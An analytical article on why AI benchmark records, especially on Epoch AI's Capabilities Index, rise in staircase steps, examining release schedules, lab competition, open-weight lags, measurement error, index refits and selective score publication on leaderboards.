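Some critics compared GPT-5 with GPT-4, including a *New Scientist* article that said the gain on many benchmarks was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Its author gave Obsolete the example of MMLU, where GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 86% and GPT-5 only a few points more. But after GPT-4's 42-point gain, GPT-5 could gain at most 14. On SWE-bench Verified, where scores were far from the ceiling, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 65%.

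Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, gave a more general explanation in Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*. He argued that progress had felt slow because "model releases are so frequent and each individual step is smaller", even though many small steps add up to a large change. He described GPT-5 as a solid step on the trend line but not a step change. The ECI data support that description. The record rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and GPT-5 raised it by 2.5 points after 58 days, close to the 2.4 points expected at that rate.

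Lambert also expected benchmark scores to rise a bit more slowly after GPT-5, but the ECI record rose almost exactly as fast as before, at 14.9 points a year in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.

Faster releases continued to make individual models less memorable. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that it was "probably getting hard to distinguish one from another" (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*). GPT-5.5 came out seven weeks after GPT-5.4 and scored 2.2 points higher on the ECI, close to the 1.9 points that the formula gives for a seven-week gap at 14 points a year.

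### Four ways to prepare the same releases

Release cadence can mislead a statistical fit as well as a reader. For Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the researchers prepared their data in four ways to check whether the choice affected the results:

- **Records on release** uses only the record-setting models.
- **Named releases** uses the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaves out minor variants.
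- **Daily maximum** uses the height of the staircase on each day.
- **Daily interpolation** also has a value for each day but joins consecutive records with straight lines.

A hypothetical laboratory improves its models by exactly one point a month. It releases Model 1 at the start, with a score of 100, and Model 2 a year later, with a score of 112. It then releases a minor update every two months until Model 3 comes out at the end of the second year, with a score of 124, and every release sets a record.

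| Preparation | Data used | Value after six months | Fitted rate, points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records on release | 8 releases | none | 12.0 |
| Named releases | Models 1, 2 and 3 | none | 12.0 |
| Daily maximum | every day | 100 | 14.2 |
| Daily interpolation | every day | 106 | 12.0 |

Only the daily maximum gives the wrong rate of progress. The best public score is on average 6 points below the laboratory's true ability in the first year, but only 1 point below it in the second. Because this gap shrinks, a line fitted to the daily values is 18% too steep.

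The error is much worse if the analyst fits each year separately to look for a change of pace. The daily maximum is flat for the whole first year, so its fitted rate is zero. In the second year, the rate is 11.7 points. The laboratory seems to have gone from no progress to rapid progress, although only its release schedule changed.

Interpolation removes this error by assuming that ability rose steadily between records, which is true of the invented laboratory but may not be true of real ones. On the ECI, interpolation turns o1-mini's step of 6.6 points into a smooth 84-day climb from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, whether or not ability rose smoothly in those weeks. Interpolation can help to measure the rate of progress over a long period, but it can't show whether a particular step was sudden. Nor can anyone calculate today's interpolated value until the next record appears.

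Using only the records avoids the flat stretches but gives busy periods more weight. If progress is perfectly steady, as in the example, the extra weight makes no difference. If the pace changes, the fitted line depends more on the period with more releases. The ECI record from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 shows this effect:

| Preparation | Fitted rate, points per year |
|---|---|
| Records on release | 13.6 |
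| Daily maximum | 12.4 |
| Daily interpolation | 12.7 |

The rate is highest with records on release because 13 of the 18 records date from o1-mini or later, a period that covers only 54% of the time but includes most of the fast progress. The daily maximum doesn't exaggerate the rate here as it did in the example, because the step that ended GPT-4's long lead was so small that interpolation adds very little during that lead.

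There is no equally clear figure for named releases, because someone has to decide which models count. OpenAI's names are a poor guide to how much a model improved. Obsolete suggests that OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to o3, which it announced in December 2024. On the ECI, o3 scored 20.9 points above GPT-4, so a chart of only GPT models would have shown most of the same generational leap, but earlier. The model released as GPT-5 would have needed another name, and its 2.9-point lead over o3 would have looked like a routine update.

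Periods with many releases could dominate Epoch AI's tests of how well each curve predicted later scores. For the two preparations based on individual releases, Epoch AI therefore measured the errors in two ways, once per release and with interpolated daily values, which give every day the same weight. Its main conclusions, including that three of its four measures of AI capability had sped up, held in all four preparations. The speed-up also appears with interpolated data, so shorter flat stretches between releases can't fully explain it.

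## How many laboratories compete near the top

A company's release schedule sets the size of its own steps, but a rival may raise the record between that company's releases. Adding companies with equally good models makes the joint record rise in smaller, more frequent steps, much as extra releases from one company would. The effect disappears if one company is far enough ahead.

### Three equal laboratories

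Suppose three equally capable laboratories each improve by one point a month and release a model every six months. Each laboratory's best score then rises in six-point steps. If their releases are staggered two months apart, the joint record rises by two points every two months. If all three release on the same day, the record rises by six points every six months, as it would with only one laboratory.

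For N equal laboratories with evenly spaced releases, an ability that rises by r points a year and a gap of T years between each laboratory's releases,

joint step = r × T / N

Real schedules are rarely so even. If the three release dates fall at random within the six-month cycle, the joint steps still average two points, but the smallest of the three averages 0.7 points and the largest 3.7.

The order of releases also affects the size of the steps. OpenAI's o3 took the ECI record from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after 16 days, with a step of 2.4 points. If the two models had come out in the opposite order with the same scores, o3's step would have been 4.4 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro would never have held the record.

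### When one laboratory is ahead

Suppose laboratory A is ahead of B and C, but all three still improve by one point a month. B releases its model two months after A, and C four months after A. The table shows how much each release adds to the joint record in a six-month cycle.

| A's lead in ability | B's step | C's step | A's next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 point | 1 | 2 | 3 |
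| 3 points | none | 1 | 5 |
| 6 points | none | none | 6 |

If A leads by three points, B's model scores one point below A's last release, and C's scores one point above it. If A leads by six points, which is one full step, neither rival can set a record, no matter when it releases its models. The staircase then looks the same as it would if A were the only laboratory, even though the three laboratories together release six models a year.

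A rival can take the record only if the time since the leader's last record is longer than the rival's lag. If the leader sets a new record every two months, a laboratory that is four months behind will never set one.

### Company staircases and the joint one

The ECI lies between these extremes. On 14 May 2024, the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within 2.3 points of each other. The table tracks the three companies from then until the release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, using Epoch AI's September 2026 dataset.

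| Best score of | Times it rose | Total rise | Mean step | Largest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 | 32.9 | 3.0 | 7.6 |
| Anthropic | 11 | 36.0 | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| Google | 7 | 27.4 | 3.9 | 8.4 |
| All developers | 14 | 33.7 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| All developers except OpenAI | 15 | 35.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 |

The three companies beat their own best scores 29 times. If every improvement had also raised the joint record, the record would have risen by an average of 1.2 points each time. Only 14 did, so the average rise was twice as large. Competition made the joint record's average step smaller than any single company's, but only a fifth smaller than OpenAI's.

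For individual models, the difference can be much larger.

| Model | Gain over the company's previous best | Gain over the joint record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.4 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.5 | none |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.8 | 0.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro was a large advance for Google but a fairly ordinary one for the field. Changes in a company's own best score show whether it has made a breakthrough, while changes in the best score across all companies show how much the best available model has improved.

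OpenAI dominates the joint record, having set 12 of the 17 records between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic set three and Google set two. OpenAI's records account for 81% of the total rise in the best score, and it held the record 86% of the time.

Yet the staircase would have had almost the same shape without OpenAI's models, as the last row of the first table shows. The record would have risen 15 times instead of 14, with almost the same average step. Some models that scored below OpenAI's best, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, would have set records. The record would have been lower for most of the period, by as much as 7.5 points after o1 came out, and o1's large step would have been missing. This calculation only removes OpenAI's models from the published scores, and the other companies might have progressed more slowly without OpenAI's example.

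An extra laboratory doesn't necessarily add steps, because the records it sets can keep rivals' models from setting their own.

### What to count as competition

Different measures of how crowded the field is follow different trends. For each half-year, the table gives the number of models in the ECI dataset, the number of developers that made them, and the number of developers whose best model was within 2.1 points of the record at the end of the period. The last count includes the leader, and 2.1 points is the average step between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.

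| Half-year | Models | Developers | Developers within 2.1 points | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second half | 27 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024, first half | 31 | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| 2024, second half | 31 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| 2025, first half | 33 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 2025, second half | 27 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 2026, first half | 41 | 12 | 2 | 4 |

The number of models released is a poor guide to the number of records. The second half of 2023 and the second half of 2025 both had 27 models, but the first had no records and the second had four. Many models are smaller versions of a flagship. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna on the same day in July 2026, with scores from 161 down to 156, and at most one of the three could have set a record.

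The number of developers doesn't match the number of records any better. It was highest in the half-year without a record, when most developers were far behind GPT-4. The number of developers near the lead fits best. There were at most two records in a half-year when one company was alone at the top, and three or four when it had a close rival. But six half-years are not much evidence, and frequent records also create close rivals, because when one company takes the lead from another, the two often end up close together.

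A fixed cutoff of 2.1 points can also exclude a serious challenger. Google was 4.5 points behind the record just before it released Gemini 3 Pro, and it gained 7.2 points with that release. It is better to compare a company's distance from the record with the size of its usual step. Google's steps averaged 3.9 points, so it could take the lead from further back than a company that releases small updates.

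By October 2026, the top had become more crowded, with three companies within three points of each other. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Google's previous release, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had scored 157 in early September. Gemini 4 Argon's nine-point gain was larger than any step on the joint staircase up to Claude Fable 5, but the model didn't set a record.

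### How long a lead lasts

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since GPT-4. It treats the short leads, typically about seven weeks, as a sign of much fiercer competition.

That count is of models, not companies. In the September dataset, OpenAI set eight of the 17 records after GPT-4 by beating its own model, so the lead changed companies only nine times. The next table lists how long each company led. The last period ends on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

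| Leading company | From | Days in the lead | Record-setting models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 | 2 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | 4 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 | 4 |
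| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 86 | 2 |

After GPT-4's first year, the median company lead was 84 days. OpenAI led for at least 180 days on three occasions. Models now lose the top position quickly partly because their own makers replace them, so a model's short time at the top is weak evidence of competition between companies. There is still good evidence that competition increased after 2023, since no company took the lead from OpenAI in GPT-4's first 11 months and companies did so five times in the following 28 months.

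Anthropic's second model in the last row, Claude Fable 5.1, came out on 1 September, two days before GPT-6 Astra, according to the dates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). On the version of the index in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee), GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. GPT-6 Astra therefore raised the record across all laboratories by about two points, or three on the October version. The step seems to be about 6.5 points when measured from Claude Fable 5, but most of that rise had already come from Claude Fable 5.1.

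Lee's figures also show that the leader depends on the subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A company can lose the overall lead and still lead in the work a particular customer cares about.

### How far behind the followers are

Most developers never set a new best score, and people usually describe their position as a lag, the time since the leaders first reached the same score. The two groups that attract the most attention are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and Chinese models. They overlap heavily because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

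Epoch AI measured how far Chinese models lagged on the ECI from 2023 to December 2025, and how far open-weight models lagged from January to May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cybersecurity version of the index. Raschka used a different scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, and has the newest figures.

| Group | Period or date | Lag | Source |
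|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
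| Best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo | 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |

These lags explain why no Chinese or open-weight model has held the ECI record. From o1 to Claude Fable 5, a new record came every 49 days on average. A developer four months behind would have needed a gap between records more than twice as long to take the lead. GPT-4's lead lasted nearly a year, but the Chinese developers were even further behind then.

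The figures don't show a clear trend, because they rest on different rules. In its 2026 comparison, Epoch AI reestimated the index many times from resampled benchmark results, and treated an open-weight model as level with a leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those trials. That rule favors the follower, and when Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. The six-month lag fits that gap better, because 8 points in six months is 16 points a year, close to the leaders' actual pace, while 8 points in four months would be 24 a year.

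For Chinese models, Epoch counted scores within one point as equal. Under that rule, the first Chinese model to match GPT-4 in the September 2026 dataset is Qwen2-72B, from June 2024. Without the rule, it is Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024, which makes the longest lag three months longer.

A small difference in score can also change a lag greatly, because the leaders' best score to date rises in steps. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, 130 days behind, counting from OpenAI's first reasoning models. On the ECI, however, R1 scored 3.1 points more than o1-mini, one of those first models, so the first model to reach its level was o1, released only 34 days before R1. The record didn't move between the two OpenAI releases, so a difference of about three points changes the lag by more than three months.

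A follower's lag in days and its gap in points also change at different times. The lag grows by one day every day until the follower releases something better. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though its score hadn't changed. The gap in points jumps whenever the leader sets a record. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports an ECI gap of five points on 1 September 2026 and notes that the gap resets with every release cycle. Claude Fable 5.1 came out that day and GPT-6 Astra two days later. If Kimi K3, the best open-weight model in the September dataset, still scored 157, the gap had grown to about nine points by 3 September, while its lag had grown by only two days.

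All of these estimates may be too low. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more aggressively for public benchmarks, which would raise their scores without an equal gain in ability. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, so the gap to the best unreleased model is probably even larger.

### What more entrants add

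More laboratories can raise the record even if the new ones are no better than the existing ones. If n equally good laboratories each release a model, and the scores follow a bell curve, the best score will probably be well above the average. The table gives the expected gap in standard deviations. The conversion to ECI points assumes a standard deviation of two points among comparable models and a trend rate of 14 points a year.

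| Models | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Gain over three models, in ECI points | Equivalent weeks of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.4 | 5 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.4 | 9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.3 | 12 |

The benefit of adding models shrinks quickly as their number grows. Going from 3 models to 100 raises the record by only about as much as three months of ordinary progress. After that, the record rises no faster than before unless the number of models keeps growing.

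Luck also affects the record less when more equally strong laboratories compete. The standard deviation of the best of three scores is 0.75 times that of a single score, and for the best of 100 it is 0.43 times.

Weaker laboratories add almost nothing to the best score. If three leading laboratories are equally good and a fourth's average is three standard deviations lower, the fourth's model has less than a one in a thousand chance of beating all three. With the same two-point standard deviation, that gap is only six ECI points.

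### More entrants or better ones?

If the number of entrants grows without limit, it can produce a steady flow of records with no improvement in the typical entrant. The statistician Yang proposed this as an explanation for Olympic records, and Krug sets out the mathematics. Suppose that Nₖ new competitors arrive in period k, all drawn from the same unchanging distribution. Each competitor so far is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the newest group includes a record-setter is its share of the total:

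chance of a record in period n = Nₙ / (N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₙ)

If each group is a times as large as the last, the previous groups are 1/a, 1/a² and so on of the size of the newest. Their total, including the newest, approaches Nₙ × a / (a − 1), and the chance of a record settles at

(a − 1) / a

If the number of competitors doubles each period, half of all periods will have a record. Yang estimated that the pool of Olympic athletes grew by about 8% from one Games to the next, which would produce a record rate of 7%, much lower than the actual rate.

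In the drift model, where the competitors themselves improve by c per period, the long-run rate for Gumbel-distributed scores of width b is 1 − e^(−c/b). The two rates are equal when

1 − 1/a = 1 − e^(−c/b)

a = e^(c/b)

c = b ln a

The match holds in every period, not only in the long run, because setting q = 1/a turns Yang's formula into (1 − q) / (1 − qⁿ), which is the formula for the drift model.

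The reason is a special property of the Gumbel distribution. The chance that one score is below x is exp(−e^(−x/b)). The chance that all of N independent scores are below x is that expression to the power N, or

exp(−N e^(−x/b)) = exp(−e^(−(x − b ln N)/b))

This is the original distribution moved up by b ln N, so the best score among N competitors has the same distribution as the score of one competitor who is b ln N points better. If N grows by a factor of a each period, the best score rises by b ln a per period on average.

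In this case, an analyst can't tell from the dates of the records or the sizes of the steps whether the number of entrants grew or the entrants improved, because the series of best scores has the same probability distribution either way. The analyst would need to look at the scatter of all models. The typical score stays the same if only the number of entrants grows, but rises if the entrants improve.

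On the ECI, the typical score rose even faster than the record, and the number of models grew far too slowly to explain the records. The dataset has 23 models from the first half of 2023, and the table above gives the number for each later half-year. By Yang's formula, fewer than two of the six half-years from July 2023 to June 2026 should have had a record. Five did, and the chance of at least five is less than 1%.

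The size of the rise is even harder to explain. If b is two points, the number of independent entrants would have to multiply by e⁷, or about 1,100, every year to produce a rise of 14 points a year.

### Laboratories that learn from each other

All of these calculations assume that the scores are independent, but they are not, because AI laboratories read the same papers, buy similar chips and hire from each other. Former OpenAI employees founded both Anthropic and Thinking Machines. Four companies had released reasoning models within ten weeks of o1's release.

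Extra entrants raise the expected best score less when models share methods. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected gap between the best of n models and the mean is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 100 models is expected to be 1.77 standard deviations above the mean instead of 2.51, about the same as the best of 16 independent models. Ten correlated models have the same expected best as between four and five independent ones. This makes it even less likely that a growing number of models explains the rise in the record.

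Simple correlation doesn't describe the ECI gains of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google well. In the five half-years from January 2024 to June 2026, the three companies didn't make their largest gains at the same time, as they would have if shared methods had reached everyone at once. OpenAI gained 13.9 points in the second half of 2024, while Anthropic gained 4.3. In the next half-year, OpenAI gained 4.8 and Anthropic 8.7.

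The data look more like catching up. In the six cases where one of the three companies began a half-year more than four points behind the record, it gained an average of 9.7 points over the next six months. In the other nine cases, the average gain was 6.3 points. Copying would produce this pattern, but so would release schedules, because a company far behind has often gone a long time without a major release and may be about to make one. Fifteen cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

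Whatever its cause, catching up strongly affects the staircase. If each company's progress varied independently, the gaps between companies would tend to grow over the years, and eventually one company would set every record, in steps as large as the improvements between its own releases. Companies that regain lost ground stay close enough to split each other's large steps into smaller ones, as Anthropic did by releasing Claude Fable 5.1 two days before GPT-6 Astra.

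## Steps produced by measurement error and rescoring

When the leading models score within a point or two of each other, measurement error can determine which one holds the record. It also tends to make the record too high, because the record is the highest score, and a high score is more likely to include an error in the model's favor.

### Why the best score is too high

Suppose that ten models all have a true ability of 150 ECI points, and that random error gives each measured score a standard deviation of 1.6 points. That is a typical error for the record-setting models on the ECI, whose 90% intervals have a median width of 5.2 points. Let σ be the standard deviation of the error and mₙ the expected highest of n draws from a standard bell curve. If the errors are independent, then

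expected best score = true ability + mₙ × σ

average score = true ability, give or take σ / √n

| Number of models | Expected best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150.0 | 150 ± 1.6 |
| 2 | 150.9 | 150 ± 1.1 |
| 5 | 151.9 | 150 ± 0.7 |
| 10 | 152.5 | 150 ± 0.5 |
| 50 | 153.6 | 150 ± 0.2 |

Adding models makes the best score to date less accurate because only the high errors count, although it makes the average more accurate because high and low errors cancel. With ten models, error alone would raise the best score by 2.5 points in about two steps.

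*Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) gives a more extreme example. A program that guesses 20 coin flips has only a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right, but if 1,000 programs try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18%. A successful program would appear to be at least 90% accurate, but it would be right only about half the time on new flips. Luck also contributes to the top score among several equally good laboratories, but the top-scoring model may really be better than the others, and would then do well on a second test too.

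The best model can still rank first when scores are inflated. Møllersen and Holsbø cite a study that built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy dropped by around 10%, but the best methods stayed in the same order.

The bias also has little effect on the long-term trend. If the error and the number of close rivals stay the same, every record score is too high by the same amount and the slope is correct. On the ECI, the error has grown, from a 90% interval 2.8 points wide for o1 to one 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5. For the best of three equal models, that would raise the bias from 0.7 to 1.7 points. The record rose by 19.8 points between those two models, so the extra point of bias would account for about 5% of the rise.

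Individual steps and waits are more sensitive to measurement error. If a record is 1.5 points too high, the chart shows too large a step and then too long a wait, because a field improving at 14 points a year needs an extra 39 days to catch up.

### Steps smaller than their uncertainty

GPT-5 Pro raised the ECI record by 0.3 points, from 150.0 to 150.3, and Epoch AI gives the new score a 90% interval of 148.9 to 152.5. Because Epoch fixes GPT-5 at exactly 150, that interval also describes the difference between the two models. GPT-5 Pro could be anywhere from 1.1 points worse than GPT-5 to 2.5 points better. Three other steps start or end at one of the index's two fixed scores, so their uncertainty can be read the same way.

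| Step | Size | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2 | −0.7 to 5.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini | 6.6 | 3.0 to 8.0 |
| o3-pro to GPT-5 | 2.5 | −1.3 to 4.0 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro | 0.3 | −1.1 to 2.5 |

Only o1-mini's step is clearly above zero.

For most of the other steps, both scores are uncertain. A simple check is whether the old record falls inside the new model's 90% interval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval, so for them the check uses the interval of the model they overtook. By this check, 12 of the 17 steps after GPT-4 are smaller than the uncertainty. The exceptions are o1-mini, o1, o3, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. Of these, only o1-mini and o1 have intervals that don't overlap the old record's interval.

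These checks are rough because the errors of two models on the same scale are correlated. If Epoch's estimate of a benchmark's difficulty is too high, every model tested on it gets too much credit, and the difference between two such models is more accurate than either score. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the two errors and ρ is their correlation, then

error of the difference = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Claude Fable 5 scored 0.77 points higher than GPT-5.5 Pro, and their intervals imply standard errors of about 1.95 and 1.80 points. If those errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 2.7 points, and the chance that Claude Fable 5 is the better model is about 61%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.2 points and the chance rises to 74%. Epoch's table doesn't give the correlations, so we can't tell from the intervals alone which small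 steps are real.

### How a refit rewrites the staircase

Epoch estimates all model abilities and benchmark difficulties together, so a new result can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. For example, if a new model does unexpectedly badly on a benchmark, the benchmark's estimated difficulty may rise, which raises the estimated abilities of other models that did well on it.

In an earlier Epoch AI table, covering models up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.03. In the September 2026 table, GPT-5.2 is ahead, 153.31 to 153.06. The difference between their scores shifted by 2.2 points, slightly more than the average step on the staircase. The next table compares every step from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro in the two versions.

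| Record | Step in the earlier table | Step in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.0 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | none | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| o1 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| o3 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.7 | 2.8 |

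Both versions have 12 steps and a similar total rise, at 28.2 and 26.9 points. But GPT-5's step doubled because o3-pro's score fell from 148.75 to 147.51, while GPT-5's score is fixed at 150.

The largest change came from splitting one model's entry in two. The earlier table lists Gemini 1.5 Pro once, dated 24 May 2024, with a score of 132.32. The later table lists a May version with 127.17 and a September version with 132.69. The September version came out after o1-mini, so it never held the record. Removing the May score of 132.32 made Claude 3.5 Sonnet a record and increased o1-mini's step by 2.5 points. Part of that step, the largest on the staircase up to Claude Fable 5, therefore depends on how Epoch dates Gemini 1.5 Pro.

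Most refits change the ranking very little. When Epoch added models from before 2023, the largest move was five places and the third-largest was one. But neighboring records are so close that moving a model one place can create or remove a step.

Corrections to a benchmark can also change scores. Epoch AI reports an error rate of 43% in the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath and rescales the results so that the best possible score counts as 100%. A raw score of 40% then becomes 70%.

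A new version of a test may stretch the scale rather than shift every score equally. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that METR had scored on both versions of its time horizon. A doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. If one model's time horizon was twice another's on the old version, it would be about 2.3 times the other's on the new one. A chart that switches versions partway through can therefore have a false step at the switch and steps of a different size after it.

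### The best result across settings

Epoch uses each model's highest score across thinking-effort settings. This is a reasonable way to measure the model's best performance, but it favors settings where random error raised the score as well as settings that work better.

Suppose a model has four equally good settings and each score has an error of 3 percentage points, as Epoch's GPQA Diamond result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet does. The highest of the four scores will be about 3.1 percentage points too high on average. Around the middle of the scale, that equals 0.6 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 1.5 on WeirdML. Combining many benchmarks doesn't remove the bias, because Epoch picks the highest result on each one. A model with only one setting doesn't have this bias, so a new model could set a record partly because it has more settings than the old leader.

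*A four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) avoids this by treating each level of thinking effort as a separate test-taker, so Claude Fable 5 has four entries. Anyone who draws a staircase from these entries still has to choose which ones to include, and using the highest of the four would bring back some of the bias.

### Choosing which model to publish

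Companies can also select a lucky score before the public sees it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores.

Singh and colleagues found that companies could test several private versions of a model and publish only one. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 private models on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, and the small company Reka had one.

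They also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The gain a company would get from many attempts is less certain. In one part of the paper, simulated testing of 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points, while in another the gain is about 50 points for 20 versions.

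Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. It estimated the bias at only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixed up lucky scores with real differences between versions, which a benchmark is meant to detect.

That distinction is sound, but overlapping margins don't answer the criticism, because random error makes picking the highest score misleading. By the formula above, Arena's 11 points imply an error of about 5 points per score. The identical copies had margins of roughly 20 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the error was about 10 points, and the best of 50 copies would score about 23 points too high. Simon Willison, a software developer, objected that Arena's first public reply skipped over the selection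 problem. Arena had stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, but the company can choose that model after seeing the scores.

Private testing could also explain some very fast changes at the top. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead back a day later. Singh and colleagues think a company is unlikely to top the list twice in a week unless it is testing several versions at once.

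Arena has since changed its rules, but not in the way that Singh and colleagues wanted. They asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. In 2025, Arena, then called LMArena, promised to mark some scores as provisional until the released model had 2,000 new votes. This applied if the company had tested more than 10 versions at once. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* applied a similar label, "preliminary", to any score based on votes from before release, however many versions the company had tested. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps that rule and still lets companies test multiple versions, see the results privately and withdraw a model during testing.

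New votes reduce the bias, because the company can't select them. If Arena combines 3,000 old votes with 3,000 new ones, an 11-point bias falls to about 5.5. A staircase that uses the score from launch day keeps all 11 points.

The ECI excludes leaderboards with this kind of score, so Arena's selection problem doesn't affect it directly. But it uses some scores that developers report themselves, and Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may choose flattering ones. Epoch reduces this risk by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

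### Requiring a minimum gain

One way to filter out false steps is to count a score as a record only if it beats every earlier score by more than a fixed margin, δ. Statisticians call such a score a δ-record. In the earlier example of equally able models with an error of 1.6 points, the second model has a 50% chance of setting an ordinary record. With a margin of 2 points, that chance falls to 19%.

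Gouet, Lafuente and colleagues (2020), in *Exact and asymptotic properties of δ-records in the linear drift model*, worked out how often such records occur under steady progress. For Gumbel-distributed scores of width b, with q = e^(−c/b) as before, the chance settles at

chance of a δ-record = (1 − q) / (1 − q + q × e^(δ/b))

On the ECI, about one release in 12 set an ordinary record. If b is 2 points, requiring a 2-point margin should reduce that to about one in 31, or roughly seven of the 205 releases after GPT-4. The actual number is eight, so the large ECI steps are about as common as we would expect from steady progress.

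A weakness of a fixed margin is that small real gains never count, even when they add up. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose by 3.8 points in four steps, each smaller than 2 points.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a leaderboard that solves this problem by comparing each new score with the last score it accepted, so small gains can accumulate until they pass the margin. Blum and Hardt designed it for machine-learning competitions in which people submit many attempts and learn from the scores. In one attack, a participant submits random answers, keeps the sets that happen to score above 50% and combines them by majority vote. The combined answers score well on the questions behind the public leaderboard but no better than guessing on others. The Ladder limits this by showing a new score only when it is sufficiently better than the last one accepted.

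The table applies a 2-point margin to the ECI records in both ways. It leaves out the rounding that the original Ladder applies to each accepted score.

| Record | Step | δ-record? | Gain over last accepted score | Accepted by the Ladder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.32 | no | 0.32 | no |
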